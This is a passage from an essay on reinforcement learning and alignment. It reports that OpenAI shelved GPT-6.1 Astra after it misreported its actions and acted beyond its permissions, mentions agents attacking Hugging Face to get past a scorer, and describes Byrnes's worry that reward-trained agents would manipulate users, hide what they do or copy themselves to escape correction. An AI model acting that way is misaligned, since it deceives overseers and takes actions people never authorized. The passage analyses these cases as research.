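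He also qualifies his claim by calling the audits very imperfect, though the best measure available. People can still read and understand what current models do, and they rely on this to write training data and check results. That will stop working when models act in ways people can't follow, a problem he considers unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge and made little progress. He also notes that because models are easy to change, it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude.

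Leike works for the company whose models did well, and the audits used language models to judge language models, so the judges may share some blind spots with the models they judged. But he was reversing his own warning, and he had spent years studying how agents go wrong. His account is strong evidence that reward training need not produce the feared behaviour in models of that generation, at least when developers look for it. It does not show whether the same methods will work on the next generation.

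### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

Eight months later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to do things it did not have permission to do without checking with the user.

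The model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Developers wanted this improvement, but the model would also carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it work through obstacles.

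These reports all rely on one *Wall Street Journal* article and give no rates, so it is unclear how much worse the model was. They still support the claim of persistence. The models of early 2025 often failed to measure a block twice, and eighteen months later a developer held back a model partly because it did not stop when it should have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also kept working on tasks they could not solve. The deep RL expectation of persistence has held, but developers wanted persistence and trained for it, so a theory of emergent drives is not needed to explain it.

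The claim of stable goals has much less support. As far as the reports show, GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits while trying to finish whatever task a user had given it, so its goal would have changed with the user. It may have learned a general tendency to get tasks done, or to make them look done, that does not include staying within its permissions. That would be the kind of goal misgeneralization seen in CoinRun. If finishing a task and finishing it with permission nearly always coincided in training, the model could not have learned the difference from the reward. This explanation is only a guess, because OpenAI had not yet found the cause of the regression.

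The reports also don't show that the model had a harmful goal. A persistent agent can do damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, for example by using a tool that its user never authorized. The people who expected reward training to create dangerous agents were therefore partly right about the danger, but the cases so far can be explained without the lasting, hidden goals that many of them had in mind. Nobody has ruled out such goals, because a model that had them might behave well when tested.

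The decision also qualifies Leike's optimism without refuting it. His near-zero figure concerned a particular kind of misconduct in Anthropic's models, and OpenAI found the problems before it released the model. But a developer that had published years of research on misbehaving agents still trained a model that was worse than its predecessor in this respect, so improvement from one model to the next is not automatic. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. If later versions then stay within their limits without becoming lazy again, that will be good evidence for Leike's view that developers can correct such behaviour as they scale up reward training.

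## Whether human data can be left behind

Language models start from human text, however much reinforcement learning developers add later. David Silver and Richard Sutton think this start will eventually hold the models back, and the best evidence for their view is a Go program from 2017. Andrej Karpathy thinks nobody knows a workable alternative. All three have long experience of reinforcement learning.

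### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The original AlphaGo learned from human games first, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and only the rules of Go. DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

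That score is a poor measure of what the human games had cost, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. It used a newer type of network and merged the policy and value networks into one, and in the paper's tests each change was worth about 600 rating points. A player who is D points stronger should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is 99.9% for a gap of 1,200 points. The new network might therefore have won nearly every game even if it had learned from people.

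Two other comparisons are more informative. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master used the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. Master also used some hand-made descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain the whole difference.

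A Go program could learn without human games, and starting from them may have made it somewhat weaker. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played its own variations more often. It learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, only late in training. But it could practise in a perfect simulation of Go, where every game had a definite winner. Most of the work people want from AI can't be simulated perfectly and has no such definite result.

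### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say imitation can reproduce many human abilities but cannot produce discoveries that people have not yet made. They also think developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model.

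A chat assistant usually handles one request and carries little over to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a single stream of experience lasting months or years. A health assistant, for example, could track a person's sleep and exercise over months and change its advice if the long-term trend was bad. It could also accept short-term setbacks for a later benefit.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions, and they call such rewards grounded. Examples include exam results, heart rate, the measured strength of a new material and the opinion of someone who has eaten a cake. In RLHF, by contrast, a rater typically judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, much as an expert might judge a cake by reading the recipe. Silver and Sutton argue that these advance judgments limit what an agent can achieve, since it gets no credit for a strategy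 whose value the raters fail to see.

An agent that maximized one such number would be a bad assistant, so they propose a second network that combines signals to suit the user's request. In a simple version, with invented terms, the reward for "improve my fitness" might be

reward = w₁ × heart-rate improvement + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps walked

The agent learns to increase this reward, while a slower process adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ based on how satisfied the user is. If the user complains of exhaustion, w₃ might fall and w₂ rise. A little human feedback would guide a lot of learning that involves no people.

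Silver and Sutton also think the move to language models threw out "the baby with the bathwater". In their account, human raters replaced value functions, knowledge from human text reduced the need for exploration, and human-style reasoning reduced the need for a learned model of the world. This is only partly right, because early RLHF with PPO still used a value function. By contrast, Shunyu Yao thinks this reliance on prior knowledge is what finally made reinforcement learning general.

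*Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives AlphaProof as its first example of the new era. AlphaProof was exposed to about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million of its own, a thousand times as many. However, it combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains. The paper's other example from mathematics, DeepSeek's work on R1, also began with a pretrained model. These systems support the claim that experience can become the larger source of learning, but both still relied on human data.

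### Sutton's objection and Oak Lab

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, predicting the next token gives the model no goal in the outside world, and without a goal no action counts as right or wrong, so the model cannot learn from how its actions turn out. Patel suggested that human text might still be a good place to start before learning from experience. Sutton answered that this was possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and methods that make better use of computation overtake theirs.

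Sutton had drawn this conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". His point about goals is a strong objection to pretraining alone, but a weaker one to models trained with verifiable rewards. Those models learn from success and failure, although that learning normally stops before people use them.

In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed explained to Sequoia Capital what their company, Oak Lab, would do instead. They start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. No dataset or simulator can prepare an agent for all of it, so the agent has to keep learning about the part it is in. Javed's example is a drone that flies by echolocation. Engineers could generate artificial training data for it only after working out how it should fly that way, whereas the drone could learn from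 its own echoes.

The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and fixed it, and that he wanted the agent to do this itself.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what a network already knows. Oak Lab's remedy has two parts, and the first is to give every weight its own step size:

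wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and αᵢ is the step size. If two weights both have a gradient of 2, but one has a step size of 0.1 and the other 0.0001, the first moves by 0.2 and the second by 0.0002. The network would learn the step sizes too, so that most weights barely moved when a new example arrived. The second part is continual backprop, an algorithm that Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. In ordinary training, the weights start out random and gradually become less varied. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training determines which are useful.

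Sutton is less opposed to human knowledge than his reputation suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he called language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, and said the big disagreement is over models that stop learning afterwards. He named one exception, the coding tool Cursor, which updates some of its models with data from many users.

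The plan is hard to judge. Javed doubts that anyone could add these algorithms to an existing language model, so Oak Lab would have to train a new one from scratch. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, so poor early results would not show whether the theory is right. In the interview, he and Sutton described the company's plans but no results.

### The larger bet

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. It aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". By April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de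 IA* (2026).

In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's six new senior staff. Three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II. The company had apparently published no research results by then, so its valuation reflects Silver's record in games and is little evidence that the method works elsewhere.

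Jerry Tworek, who had led work on o1, also left OpenAI and founded Core Automation. The Decoder reports that he considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces, and that he thought OpenAI had become too commercial for such basic research. His departure is interesting because he had seen firsthand how reinforcement learning succeeded on pretrained models.

### Karpathy's answer

Karpathy responded to Sutton's interview in an October 2025 post. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he agreed that language models depend on human choices at every stage, and that the field may be exploiting a known method too much and exploring too little. But he rejected two popular arguments for starting from nothing. He was not persuaded by the success of AlphaZero, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules, or by the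 example of animals, because they do not start from nothing.

Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a zebra can run after its mother a few minutes after birth. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the ability. He thinks much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. He believes people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and very little for solving problems.

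Developers cannot repeat evolution, and Karpathy says he does not know how anyone would. But they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it enough built-in knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to build on. In the post, which MarketNews reproduces, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and one possible solution to the cold start problem. He compares the resulting models to ghosts, because they imitate people without having grown up as animals do, and he wants researchers to make them somewhat more like animals over time.

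Patel objected that evolution does not hand down knowledge in this way. The human genome holds about three gigabytes by his figure, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit for each connection would take about 12,500 gigabytes. Evolution must therefore have supplied a way of learning, and most of the detail is learned later.

Karpathy agreed that the comparison was imperfect, but said that in pretraining the network also acquires something like a way of learning. Besides absorbing facts, it develops internal procedures for picking up new patterns from its prompt. He suspects that the facts make agents worse, because agents rely on them too heavily and do badly on tasks that go beyond what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and solve problems, a position close to Sutton's.

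Patel's objection weakens the analogy more than the practical argument. The genome shows that a compact starting point can be enough, but evolution needed an enormous search to find it. Sutton is betting that researchers can design one, and Karpathy doubts it. Some of this disagreement may come from experience. Silver's Go program succeeded from random weights, while Karpathy's web agents at OpenAI rarely found a reward without demonstrations.

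### Could the pretrained start be a trap?

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, take a position between the two. They agree that reinforcement learning from random weights is hopeless in ordinary language, but they suspect that text prediction leaves a model with poor reasoning habits that later reward training cannot undo. Most text gives conclusions without the steps behind them, so a model can reduce its errors by learning which words tend to go together instead of how to reach the answer.

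Researchers tested how well reasoning transfers by asking models to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, each a single symbol. To print the letter K, a program has to raise the number in a memory cell to 75, the code for that letter, and then give the print command. Befunge programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction. The prompts included the full rules and examples with explanations.

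| Model | Brainf\*\*k: print two letters | Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | Befunge: print two letters | Befunge: factorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2% | 9% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o1 | 65% | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0% |

All these tasks are easy in Python, so the models' skill clearly depended on the language. But o1 also began with pretraining, and it did far better than the others in Brainf\*\*k. Han and colleagues think its reinforcement learning probably helped. If so, reinforcement learning can undo at least some of the bad habits they worry about. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what later models can do. The results also don't show how well a Python programmer would do after reading the same prompt.

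Han and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of human data in Go, since DeepMind had changed several things at once. On a small 9×9 board, they trained one agent by reinforcement learning alone. A second agent first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in RLHF. The agent without human data won 92% of games when the penalty's weight was 0.5, but only 66% when it was 0.1.

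These results are stronger evidence that the penalty hurt performance than that the human games did. The gap narrowed as the penalty weakened, and Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, both agents could reach the same play. But they argue that developers of language models cannot drop the penalty without risking gibberish. This concern is fair when the reward is learned, but less so when a program can check the answer.

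Their last experiment used a small Qwen model and multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles.

| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
| Imitation of bare answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |

After the model was trained to imitate answers without reasoning, it stopped writing out any reasoning, so reinforcement learning had none to improve. This is good evidence against training on answers alone, but weak evidence against pretraining in general, because all three versions started from the same pretrained model.

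Han and colleagues propose to begin with reinforcement learning on artificial puzzles that use only a few symbols, make the puzzles gradually harder, and then transfer the reasoning ability to language. A separate memory would hold facts. Karpathy's cognitive core is a similar idea, but he would start with a network full of knowledge and remove some of it. No one has yet demonstrated either approach at the scale of a modern language model.

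### What would such an agent want?

An agent that learned mostly from experience might be very capable and still pursue the wrong goals. Steven Byrnes, who researches this problem full-time, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could surpass people. But he argued in April 2025 that Silver and Sutton's plan for the reward would make the agents dangerous.

Suppose the second network can combine 100 signals in any proportions. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and step count could earn a high reward by forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's reported happiness gives the agent a reason to manipulate or threaten the user into reporting happiness. Byrnes thinks every combination has some flaw of this kind, so a clever way of choosing between them does not help.

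Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They write that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward once people became concerned, well before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the time that real-world experiments take to limit how fast such agents improve, and they admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

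Byrnes replies that practitioners already work this way. When the CoastRunners boat goes round in circles, they change the reward and retrain it. He expects this to keep working until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere. Changing the reward would then be too late. Sutton has argued in a talk that people should not assume the worst about AIs that do not yet exist. Byrnes answers that Sutton predicts the abilities of future agents from their algorithms, and could reason about their motives the same way.

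In Byrnes's view, a language model takes most of its behaviour from the people it imitates, so kindness in such a model is at least some evidence that the kindness is real. An agent trained only on reward would have no such source and might be kind only while kindness earned it reward. Irpan similarly guessed that systems trained mainly by imitation were more likely to be aligned. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that people avoid addictive drugs because evolution shaped what they care about, and that an agent would likewise have to get its concern for the world from something other than its own reward training. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks a suitable reward probably exists, since human social instincts seem to work as one, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it.

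Nobody has built the kind of agent Byrnes describes, so his argument rests on reasoning about algorithms. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point about planning, since those agents spent days trying to get past a scorer. But those agents had learned from human text, which suggests that starting with human text gives less protection than he hopes.

### Evidence that could decide it

The most useful experiment would repeat Han and colleagues' comparison without the KL penalty, on tasks that have no perfect simulator. Two agents would have the same design and total computing budget, but only one would be pretrained on human text. If the agent without pretraining overtook the other as the budget grew, Silver and Sutton's case would be much stronger. If the pretrained agent stayed ahead at every feasible budget, Karpathy would be right for practical purposes, even if the order might reverse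 at larger budgets.

If a model learned to reason on artificial puzzles and then needed much less human text to master language, that would support Han and colleagues' argument. Silver and Sutton's claim of a ceiling is easier to check. They write that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", and any new theorem that such an agent proves counts against the strict form of that claim. A milder form would gain support if additional reinforcement learning improved pretrained models less and less while agents trained mainly on experience kept improving.

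Sutton often argues for learning during use alongside learning from experience, but the two are separate. If developers found a way for existing language models to keep updating their weights without forgetting, they would meet his main complaint and keep the human data. If only networks trained from the start with Oak Lab's algorithms could do this, Javed's prediction would have come true. Byrnes's objection could be tested with an agent that has learned from grounded rewards, can hide a flaw in its reward from its users, and would gain by hiding it. If the agent reported the flaw anyway, and kept doing so as it became better at deceiving, that would be evidence against him.
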